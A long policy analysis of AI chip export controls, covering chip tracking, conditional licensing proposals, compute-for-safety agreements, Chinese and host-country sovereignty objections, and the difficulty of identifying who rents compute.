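The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the requirement, said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account.

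On November 30, Nvidia made part of the dispute moot by announcing that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). An open-source program on the customer's servers collects operating data and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs (TecnoAndroid, 2026, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not announced penalties for customers who refuse.

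Fleet Intelligence supports cryptographic attestation on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. For Hopper chips such as the H200, it collects only operating data, so its evidence is weakest for the chips that Nvidia has sold to China under license.

Citing people familiar with the talks, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last congressional leader whose consent the bill needed agreed on December 3, 2026, to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this one. Two companion measures would go with it. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access by Chinese companies, and the Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

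The Chip Security Act aims to keep diverted chips out of China, so it gives Chinese companies no new way to obtain them. The committee's version covers exports to any foreign country, so H200s licensed for China would apparently need a security mechanism too. Chinese officials who already suspect that American chips have backdoors may not welcome this. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip in Singapore could be serving either an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Timed signals cannot distinguish the two, which is why BIS also requires customer checks under its rental rule.

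### A worked policy

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, sets out the best-developed policy for rewarding secure chips. The policy would let chipmakers export more chips without a license if the chips had approved security features. Burga built it on the AI Diffusion Rule's license-free allowance of about 1,700 H100s a year for a company in a partly restricted country. He thought smugglers would exploit the allowance by setting up shell companies, which can cost only a few thousand dollars each.

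Burga would lower the limit to 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, for countries with a higher risk of diversion. Chip models with a "High Security" certificate would keep the old limit. To get the certificate, a manufacturer would have to show either that it and BIS could regularly verify that the chips had not moved to a forbidden place, or that the chips would be much less useful for certain forbidden activities. Manufacturers could apply on the basis of location checks 60 days after the rule appeared, and on the basis of performance limits after 10 months. Both kinds of feature would have to resist or reveal tampering and be costly to remove from each chip.

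BIS lacks the staff to test all this itself, so the manufacturer would have to prove its case, for example by hiring outside experts to attack the chip. A certificate would cover every identical chip and would not have to be renewed for each shipment. Manufacturers would have to report any successful tampering immediately, and BIS could revoke the certificate.

Burga cites a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted certain sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. Large American cloud providers now offer and advertise services that meet the standard. He hopes chipmakers would compete on security in the same way.

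At 40 percent of peak speed, 200 H100s would need about four years to perform 10²⁵ operations, while 1,700 would need less than six months. The higher limit would therefore allow a company to train a substantial model, so preventing misuse would depend more on the security features.

The proposal excludes China and Russia. Burga thinks any such mechanism carries some risk of circumvention, especially by a state. His argument for the policy also works only where the United States already allows some exports. The policy starts by tightening the existing export limit, so if the features failed in Malaysia, smugglers would get no more chips than under the old limit. But if a security feature led the United States to allow sales of a previously blocked chip to China, a failure of that feature would give China chips it would not otherwise have had.

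H200 sales are an exception because BIS has been willing to license those chips for China without attestation or location checks. It could license fewer ordinary H200s and reserve the rest of the allowance for chips with those checks. If the checks failed, the United States would be no worse off than under its present rule. The AI Diffusion Rule is no longer in effect, so any version of Burga's policy would need a different legal basis.

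### Compute in return for safety commitments

Other proposals would reward a country for how safely its companies develop AI, an approach that borrows from nuclear diplomacy. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they can share in civilian nuclear technology.

Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, applies this model to chips. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement based on the treaty and an International AI Agency based on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which, as Ansari describes, carries out nuclear inspections. He would combine them with national regulation that depends on the amount of compute and a joint project by the United States and its allies to build the most advanced AI. Belfield also suggests requiring cryptographic approval from all parties for large training runs.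 If the bargain followed the nuclear one, members would accept limits and inspections in return for a reliable supply of chips.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 Lawfare essay, proposes an agreement whose members would regulate their own development of advanced AI for safety and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. It is named after Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology. Members would also work together to keep nonmembers from undercutting the agreement, and would use the position of the United States and its allies in the chip supply chain to do so. This would give countries outside the agreement a reason to join.

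Belfield's model mainly offers countries chips, while O'Keefe would also share what AI produces. Chips make enforcement easier because a supplier can stop sending them or refuse to renew a license for them, but it cannot take back a published model or the income from one. Sharing these other benefits might still persuade more countries to join, since many have little use for thousands of AI chips.

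Some proposals focus on limits. Ramiah and colleagues describe a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would use caps on operations, offline licenses and chip registries. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional AI safety treaty with mutual verification. Either could be used to enforce a bargain over chips, but both would need hardware that does not yet exist.

The nuclear comparison has weaknesses. A country needs years and large, visible plants to turn civilian uranium into weapons material, while a company can switch a cluster from a medical model to a military one overnight. Inspectors can also weigh and seal uranium, but they can't tell how many copies of a model exist. A safety commitment is easier to enforce if the supplier can check compliance before the company finishes the model.

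### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI, and the White House said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On November 10, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*).

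The dialogue has shown no public sign of taking up compute access. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official summary mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

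American officials treated chips as a separate matter. In the interview where he said he expected no change in H200 policy, Bessent also said that remote access "has been curtailed", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Trump told Fox News that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He made access depend on the chip's age and did not mention how China develops AI.

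The exchange on testing could still matter for compute access later. If a license requires safety tests, both the supplier and the holder have to accept them, and the two governments have few other forums for agreeing on them.

### A license for 10,000 chips

Suppose a Chinese company has 10,000 chips in its own data center, each as fast as an H100 but with a built-in license. The license allows the company to train a model with up to 10²⁵ operations, but requires it to test the model for dangerous abilities before going further. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that number of operations poses systemic risk.

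At 16-bit precision and 40 percent of peak speed, the cluster performs:

10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

The company's chips reach 10²⁵ operations in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, so a 30-day license would let the company pass the limit before the first renewal. The supplier also has to consider that the company might use the chips more efficiently, or double their speed by switching to 8-bit numbers.

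| Precision and share of peak speed | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40 percent | 29 days |
| 8-bit, 40 percent | 15 days |
| 16-bit, 100 percent | 12 days |
| 8-bit, 100 percent | 6 days |

If the chips cannot count operations, the license has to expire on a set date, and a supplier who wants to be certain must renew it at least every five days. Chips that can count could carry an allowance instead. An allowance of 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations per chip would last a week at 40 percent of peak speed, and a company that worked faster would have to request another sooner. Four allowances across all the company's chips add up to 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so at 40 percent of peak speed the fifth request would arrive on about day 28, just before the company reached the limit.

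With each request, the company would send attestation reports from all 10,000 chips. If 300 were missing, the authority would have to find out whether they had broken down or been moved. The company would also report how many operations each job had used, and hashes of the model weights at the beginning and end of the week, so that it could not present week five of an old training run as week one of a new one. The company would have to declare any existing model it started from, because adapting a powerful downloaded model can take far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The authority would not need to see the weights or the training data, but it would need the results of the safety tests before approving the fifth request.

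If the authority refused, the company could use only what remained of its current allowance. That could be as much as 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations for the whole cluster, about three-quarters of the number used to train DeepSeek V3. Under RAND's offline licensing scheme, the chips would then fall to 1 percent of their normal performance. The cluster would perform like 100 H100s and take eight years to complete another 10²⁵ operations. At the $25,000 per chip that Burga assumed, the company would have $250 million of hardware nearly idle.

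Refusal would also stop any services the company ran on the same chips, cutting off uninvolved customers. An authority might hesitate to refuse over a late report or a disputed test. It could issue a separate allowance for running finished models, if attestation could show that the chips were running only software approved for that purpose. The license would also need a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. Otherwise, the company's business would depend on the supplier's goodwill every week.

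The company would also keep its latest saved copy of the model, which by day 28 would already have been trained with 96 percent of the computing the license allows without a test. An authority worried about dangerous abilities would therefore want the first test much earlier, perhaps after the second allowance on day 14.

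## Sovereignty objections from China and from host countries

A company whose chips need a new license every week can use them only while a foreign authority agrees. American supporters of conditional access intend this dependence, but it is Chinese critics' main objection, because a country does not control computing power that a rival can switch off or monitor. Governments that host data centers for Chinese customers object less strongly. They generally accept that they need American chips, but they oppose some American rules about who may use machines on their territory.

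### Four Chinese objections

Chinese critics combine four complaints: the supplier could cut off access, it could spy on the work, some data is not allowed to leave China, and one country sets the rules for everyone else. A remedy for one may not help with the others.

Recent US decisions give some basis for the fear of a cut-off. The US government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, approved the H200 in December and restricted large rentals eleven months later. Few of these decisions depended on what a particular Chinese customer had done with its chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held back new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing to the United States. A Chinese company that had kept every promise to its cloud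 provider could therefore still lose access to its chips because of a dispute over mineral exports.

The November rule has also affected more customers than its text requires. It sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for rentals to Chinese companies, but Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that sellers have told neoclouds to exclude Chinese customers altogether if they want to keep buying chips. Leon, in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*, cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia has also told server makers to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia for now. A small Chinese renter could therefore lose access that the US government did not mean to take away.

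Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) sets out a detailed Chinese objection to surveillance. It responds to a draft BIS rule that the administration withdrew in March 2026. Under the leaked draft, buyers of more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would probably have needed prior approval. The Fudan analysts expected that applicants would have to disclose the data center's purpose, its tenants and even the design of the models, which they called "one-way transparency". They also thought American officials might claim a right to enter data centers abroad and read the operating logs, which would make each one something like a US "enclave" on foreign soil. Some of this was guesswork about a draft that never took effect, but the November rule does make data centers investigate who owns their customers.

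The objection about data comes from Chinese law, so the United States cannot remove it by offering better rental terms. Since March 2024, companies have needed a government security assessment before sending abroad "important data", or personal information on more than a million people in a year. Regulators define important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Chinese AI companies complain that approvals are slow even for anonymized data, according to Jiemian's *China's AI firms hit fragmented global rules as overseas expansion gathers pace*. In Malaysia, a developer can train on public web text more easily than on Chinese hospital or bank records, and work on restricted data needs chips inside China.

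Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. He said it interfered in China's normal trade with other countries. The Fudan analysts describe a world where the United States designs the chips, sets the rules and collects the rents. Their example is the withdrawn draft, which would have required security assurances from the host government and investment in American AI from the buyer for projects with more than 200,000 GB300s. The United Arab Emirates had already accepted comparable terms in 2025, when it agreed to remove Huawei equipment and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in US energy and AI projects. Milder terms would not fully resolve this complaint if Washington alone could set and change them.

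### The H20 backdoor dispute

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way for someone other than the owner to access or control a device. The US government had just agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the chip. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have location tracking, and it claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It asked Nvidia for supporting documents but published no technical evidence of its own.

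Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On August 5 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches or spyware either, and that adding such features would be a gift to hackers.

The regulator did not prove its claim, but Nvidia cannot easily disprove it, because much of the design is secret and a small hidden circuit would be hard to find among tens of billions of transistors. Chips with features for proving how they are used would intensify the disagreement. Their disclosed features could include an expiring license, which is the kind of remote control the regulator alleged, and a location check that reports roughly where the chip is.

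Nvidia has since moved somewhat toward monitoring. Its Fleet Intelligence software is now mandatory for foreign neoclouds. The software is not a backdoor, because the customer installs it and can read its source code, but it regularly gives an American company information about machines that others own.

### Beijing's guidance on buying American chips

In August 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to press reports. In November they ordered new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips, according to Reuters sources cited in Al Bayan's *الصين تحظر استخدام الرقائق الأجنبية في مراكز البيانات الحكومية*. The order covered the H20 and required projects less than 30 percent complete to give up any foreign chips they had installed or planned to buy. Officials would consider projects further along case by case.

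This order reaches many private companies because state funding is common. Most Chinese data centers have received some state money, and AI data center projects have received more than $100 billion since 2021. One private developer in the northwest had to suspend a project that would have used Nvidia chips. The sources did not know whether the order applied nationwide or only in some provinces.

Beijing has been cautious about the H200 as well, letting large internet companies have some while many more chips reportedly waited in Hong Kong for its approval. Fear of backdoors explains this only in part, since officials who believed that Washington could disable an H200 or spy through it would have reason to keep the chip out of Alibaba's data centers too. Limited imports make more sense if Beijing also wants to reserve most of the market for Chinese chipmakers while letting its developers get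 some of the chips they need. In *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (The Korea Times, 2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings said that the biggest change since 2022 was China's growing confidence in its own chip supply. The two motives are compatible, because using Chinese chips also addresses the fear of backdoors.

### The official response to the November 2026 rule

On November 17, the day after BIS announced the rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect the country's "sovereignty, security and development interests", The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports. It also asked for talks. Two days later, Xi told Trump that the two sides should manage their disagreements and keep them from escalating. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As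 China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing held back because it knew that divisions inside the US government lay behind the rule, and because renewed Chinese controls on rare earths would have destroyed the trade truce.

### What Chinese companies do

Chinese companies have rented American chips abroad when the rules allowed it. Before the November rule, Tencent had a deal to lease 100,000 AI chips in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe after the White House said the company had used such chips in Thailand. Under one proposal, Moonshot would have paid 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer.

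Tan suggested that Chinese companies prefer third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily on US soil. Tencent's deal with Oracle complicates this explanation, since the surveillance law Tan cites applies to American cloud providers. The law would still have applied to the deal, even though US agencies would have lost the practical advantages they have at home. Factors such as available space and electricity, or a wish to avoid American political attention, may also have influenced the choice.

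A company and its government can judge the same rental differently because they stand to lose different things. A developer that waits two years for better Chinese chips may lose its customers to a rival that rented. A developer that rents and is then cut off still has the weights it downloaded and can look for another provider. The government has to consider that all of its developers could lose access at once, perhaps during a military crisis. It also wants customers for Chinese chips. These interests diverged in share prices on November 17, when the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI lost as much as 6.5 and 6.8 percent and the chip manufacturer SMIC gained as much as 9 percent, according to The Business Times.

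Renting chips abroad may still suit the Chinese government for now, because it gives Chinese developers computing power without putting foreign chips in Chinese infrastructure, where a backdoor could do the most harm. This could explain why Beijing bars American chips from state-funded data centers but protests when Washington stops Chinese companies from renting them in Malaysia.

### Chinese limits on using compute abroad

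Beijing's controls on data and technology increasingly limit what companies can do with compute they rent abroad, though it does not appear to have banned renting it. In July 2026 the commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and others about restricting the transfer of key training data overseas, according to a Financial Times report described in Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *China’s ODI Rules Just Changed* warns companies investing abroad that copying training data or models to foreign servers may require approval as a technology export.

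In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover core technology for models that are trained on important data and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Running such a model abroad would count as an export, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A company that ran the model on its own infrastructure abroad could qualify for an automatic license. The government also promised streamlined procedures for open-source models.

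One part of the proposal took effect immediately, and since October 16 companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Exports already under way must also be registered. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list and suggests that Beijing is gathering information before it decides what to license. Companies must register when they sell or license a technology abroad or transfer control of it to a foreigner, and the ministry can add other cases. It is less clear whether a company must register when it uploads its own model to a rented server.

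The proposal would leave Chinese developers with a trade-off between easier Chinese approval and better access to American chips. They could most easily get Chinese approval to run a large model in a foreign data center they own, but US rules make it very hard to put advanced American chips there. They have a better chance of using American chips in a data center someone else owns, but they might then need a Chinese license decided case by case. A Chinese-owned data center with Chinese chips would avoid both problems, if the developer could get enough of those chips.

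### Objections from host countries

The November rule's license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies to local cloud companies but not to their American competitors there. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* calls this a "two-tier operating environment".

Singapore's government distinguishes between helping the United States and enforcing American rules. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore was "not here to implement or enforce the export controls of other countries", according to The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*. But he offered to facilitate American checks, as Singapore did in June 2025 when BIS inspected Megaspeed, a data center company suspected of diverting chips. Singapore's home affairs ministry has also complained that the US Justice Department and the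 FBI gave little help with Singapore's own investigation, despite repeated requests.

The distinction between helping with inspections and enforcing the American rule may be hard to maintain. BIS could lower a country's status in the US export control system if it decides that the country tolerates evasion, according to Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026), and Washington may not consider help with inspections enough.

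Malaysia has more at stake. Industry sources cited in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. The government cannot easily check this figure because Malaysian rules did not require operators to name their users. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the US rule could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027 in the worst case, with data centers disrupted for six months and a quarter of ongoing construction postponed.

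Malaysian ministers have mostly promised to comply. Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, said that anyone who wanted American chips had to follow American rules. But he objected that he had seen no documents showing that data center tenants had reexported chips, and "we cannot simply accuse", he told reporters, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. He also wanted the United States to check buyers itself and tell Malaysia which companies planned to bring in chips. The pressure has also led Malaysia to prepare a law that would make data centers disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import.

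In Brazil the complaint is mainly about competition. The software association ABES, which represents about 2,000 companies, said the rule could put Brazilian firms at a disadvantage to American subsidiaries, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reported that the government set up a task force and considered contesting the rule, but that officials were not very worried at first and recognized how much control the United States has over chip supply. Antonelli (2026), in *Entre Washington e Pequim*, accepts that the American security concern is serious but objects that the rule makes Brazil's decisions about its own infrastructure depend on a foreign power's continuing permission.

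Brazil had begun to look for alternatives before the rule. In August 2026 its government announced a computing center in Rio de Janeiro with Huawei and the Chinese AI company iFlytek, costing 1.276 billion reais over five years. The government will also buy a supercomputer of about 7,200 petaflops through a separate tender, according to Correio Braziliense's *União anuncia pacote de R$ 2,2 bilhões para ampliar soberania digital* (2026). That is the peak speed of roughly 3,600 to 7,300 H100s, depending on the numerical precision of the calculations. If the winning bid uses advanced Nvidia chips, a Brazilian public laboratory will need an American license to get them.

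Indonesia and Thailand face the same license requirement, though less is publicly known about their governments' positions.

These complaints are easier to satisfy than China's. The five governments want clear rules, evidence and equal treatment for their own companies. Washington could give them much of this by extending the exemption for American companies to local operators that pass an audit. It could still bar those operators from serving large Chinese customers, so the change would do little for China.

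### Testing the remedies

Four arrangements might answer some of the objections: hosting in a neutral country, joint operation, chip designs that both sides can inspect, and limits on when the supplier may withdraw access.

| | Risk of cut-off | Foreign surveillance | Data that may not leave China | One-sided rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral host | Little help while the host needs American licenses | Some help if the operator is not American | No help | Some help |
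| Joint operation | Depends on who can block a shut-off | Some help, since both sides see the same records | Helps only if the site is in China | The most help |
| Open designs | No help | Helps against hidden functions | No help | Little help |
| Limits on withdrawal | Helps while the supplier keeps its word | No help | No help | Some help |

Singapore has some of the qualities of a neutral host. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said he wanted it to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", according to Chen's *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*. But Singaporean operators need American licenses for their own chips and may need further ones to serve large Chinese tenants, so Singapore could be unable to guarantee a Chinese company's access even if it treated the company fairly.

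A host country could act neutrally only if Washington gave it a fixed-term license to choose its own tenants under agreed rules. American officials would then have to rely on the host to notice military work. They might trust a host that consulted them about every doubtful customer, but a Chinese tenant would hardly consider that host neutral.

Under joint operation, the United States, China and perhaps other countries would run a data center together. Part ownership does not guarantee supply. In the 1970s, Iran acquired an indirect 10 percent share in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company based in France, but it never received enriched uranium from the company. Iranian officials have since cited this as a reason to enrich uranium at home. A Chinese partner that the others could outvote would face a similar risk. If China could veto a shut-off, it would have secure access, but the United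 States could not stop a project it considered dangerous.

Open designs, which FlexHEG's developers recommend, would answer the H20 complaint better than another denial from Nvidia, because Chinese engineers could look for hidden functions themselves. They would also need to check the finished chips, since a factory could add something not in the published design. Inspection would not remove the risk of a cut-off, because a shutdown mechanism that works as described still lets a foreign authority stop the chip.

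Limits on withdrawal address that risk directly. An agreement could list the acceptable grounds for withdrawal, require notice and send disputes to an arbitrator. But a notice requirement would weaken the supplier's control, because the customer could keep computing until the notice period ended. At 40 percent of peak speed, a cluster the size of Tencent's 15,000 B200s performs about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in a week, more than twice what DeepSeek V3 took to train. A supplier that had to give 90 days' notice would lose most of the control that makes renting out compute attractive.

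The notice period could depend on the reason for suspension. A provider might suspend a customer immediately over evidence of military use or a refused safety test, but have to give months of notice after a change in trade policy. This would protect a company that had kept its promises. The United States and China would still have to agree on who judges the evidence. A contract with a cloud provider also would not bind the US government, which can change its rules quickly. BIS put its November rule into effect three days after announcing it. A treaty would be a stronger promise, though a country can withdraw from one.

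The two countries could also arrange a substitute supply. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states whose normal supply fails. Nobody can store unused computing time, but several countries could keep spare chips for companies that lose access through no fault of their own. If the spare chips were American, however, Washington would have to give up its power to block their use as well.

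## Can a provider know who is using the compute, and for what?

An agreement that lets a provider immediately cut off military customers works only if the provider can recognize them. Every form of conditional access similarly depends on knowing who the customer is, how much compute it uses in total, and what it uses the compute for. Providers can measure the compute they supply quite accurately, but they often struggle to find out who is behind a customer, and they can learn little about the purpose of the work without reading it.

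### Who is behind a customer

US rules treat a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary as Chinese, so a provider has to find out who owns each customer, and a chip supplier who owns the provider. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, shows how hard this can be. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, and took its current name in March 2023, according to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. By 2025 it had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks.

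The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over the possible diversion of chips to China. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. American and Singaporean officials inspected the company that month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The authorities have not disclosed any charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

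Investigators and journalists have asked where Megaspeed's chips are, who controls the company, and who rents from it. Counting the chips should be easier than answering the other questions. Bloomberg compared trade documents with the data centers it could find and reported a mismatch, but no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China, according to the Thai outlet Thairath. Nvidia said it had inspected the sites several times and accounted for all the chips. In November 2026 Malaysia was still investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had reexported any chips, although Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence of this. Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to count its chips but has not disclosed how many it owns, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

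A count would not show who controls the company. In a letter described in his office's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025), Senator Tom Cotton called Megaspeed a spin-off of a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Two months later, Nvidia said Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that its owners ran it entirely from outside China, according to a Deutsche Welle report summarized in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. C4ADS has since described a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. These accounts do not necessarily conflict, since a person can have ties to China without being a Chinese shareholder. US law does not exclude a company just because its owners have such ties, but a careful supplier would want to know about them.

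Company registers can also fail to show who runs a business. One executive stopped being a registered director of Megaspeed in November 2023, but American officials interviewed her as its chief executive in June 2025. A chief executive does not have to be a director, so this was not necessarily improper, but a check of the registered directors would have missed her. Singapore's home affairs ministry later barred her from the country for giving inaccurate information "to downplay her role" at the company, though it found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offense.

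According to UA.News, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries in June 2024 and remained its largest customer. Scripps News reports that corporate filings also link Megaspeed's subsidiaries to Alibaba, partly through pledges of collateral. These ties don't make Alibaba an owner. A lender that is also the largest customer could have a lot of influence without clearly counting as a beneficial owner under Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme. Many in the industry believed before November 2026 that renting chips this way was legal.

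Many chips reach data centers through intermediaries such as server makers and resellers. In November 2026 Singapore charged two companies and an executive over 917 servers that the companies had bought in 41 transactions. Prosecutors allege that the buyers had reason to believe the servers were linked to criminal activity by the seller. If each server held eight H100s, the companies bought more than 7,000 chips in total, but only about 180 per transaction on average.

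Intermediaries can also supply buyers that any screening list would identify. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which has military ties, has been on the Entity List since 2001. According to procurement records that it published and later deleted, it bought four H200s for $250,000 in October 2026. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, often as part of much larger contracts with companies that had no relevant credentials. These purchases are small, but they show that a supplier can check its own customer properly and still not know who ends up with the chips.

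### Nvidia's reported limit on Chinese business

Nvidia has reportedly tried to reduce the problem by requiring data center operators to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers. The Financial Times reported the requirement on November 3, 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, Nvidia's sales staff had passed on the requirement verbally since the summer, and it applied worldwide but only to future contracts.

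Accounts differ on whether the limit applies to revenue or chips. TechRadar describes it as a share of revenue, while CNBC reported that Nvidia would not sell to companies that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese customers, according to Singh. The difference can matter. If Chinese customers pay 40 percent more per chip than others, an operator that rents them half its chips gets 58 percent of its revenue from them.

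Under either version, large operators can still supply a great deal of compute to China. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to one Chinese company, about 65 times the amount that now requires a US license. An operator that rented all of its 700 H100s to a Chinese start-up would be below the US threshold but break Nvidia's rule. Nvidia's limit mainly makes operators less dependent on Chinese customers, so they have less reason to overlook a suspicious one. But it also gives an operator near the limit a reason to count a doubtful customer as non-Chinese.

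TechRadar reports that Nvidia has more than halved the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips this year. Nvidia therefore has fewer operators to check, but those operators may still serve as many customers as before.

### Customers who use several providers

A provider can count the chip-hours it sells to a customer but not the ones the customer buys elsewhere. Suppose a Chinese company wants 5,000 H100s, with an aggregate TPP of about 79 million. It could stay below the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million by renting about 715 chips from each of seven unconnected operators, since each would provide only 11.3 million TPP. To match Tencent's 15,000 B200s this way, it would need 46 operators. Splitting therefore works better for medium-sized projects than for the largest ones.

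A customer can also evade a limit on total operations by splitting its purchases among providers. Under Heim and Egan's December 2023 proposal, a company could have bought 4.9 × 10²⁵ operations from each of three providers, for a total of 1.47 × 10²⁶, and exceeded the threshold of 10²⁶ without setting off even the 50 percent warning.

A customer can easily run separate experiments, or copies of a finished model, at different sites. A single large training run is much harder to split because the chips have to exchange so much data. The November rule might also count sites linked for such a run together. But if the customer's own software connects the sites, their operators may not know about each other, and the license requirement depends on what the chip supplier knows.

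Pooled reporting would catch the simplest cases. The table shows what it could reveal about the 5,000 chips.

| How the company gets the chips | What one operator sees | What a pooled report would show |
|---|---|---|
| Seven rentals in its own name | A customer using 11.3 million TPP | One customer using 79 million |
| Seven subsidiaries that disclose their parent | A subsidiary using 11.3 million TPP | 79 million, if reports name the ultimate parent |
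| Seven shell companies with hidden owners | What looks like an unrelated small customer | Seven small customers, perhaps with similar dates or payments |
| Five rentals that operators report and two that they do not | A customer using 11.3 million TPP | About 57 million |
| 715 rented chips and 4,285 of its own | A customer using 11.3 million TPP | 11.3 million |

Reports would have to cover customers far below the limit. If providers compared only their lists of customers approaching it, as Egan and Heim suggested, they would miss a company that bought a tenth of the limit from each of ten providers. Lower reporting levels would catch that company but would also mean collecting information about many harmless customers. Because providers compete with each other, Egan and Heim also recommended government guidance on what providers could share under antitrust law. A government office could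 avoid some of this difficulty by collecting the reports and matching customers itself, using company registration numbers because names can be spelled in several ways.

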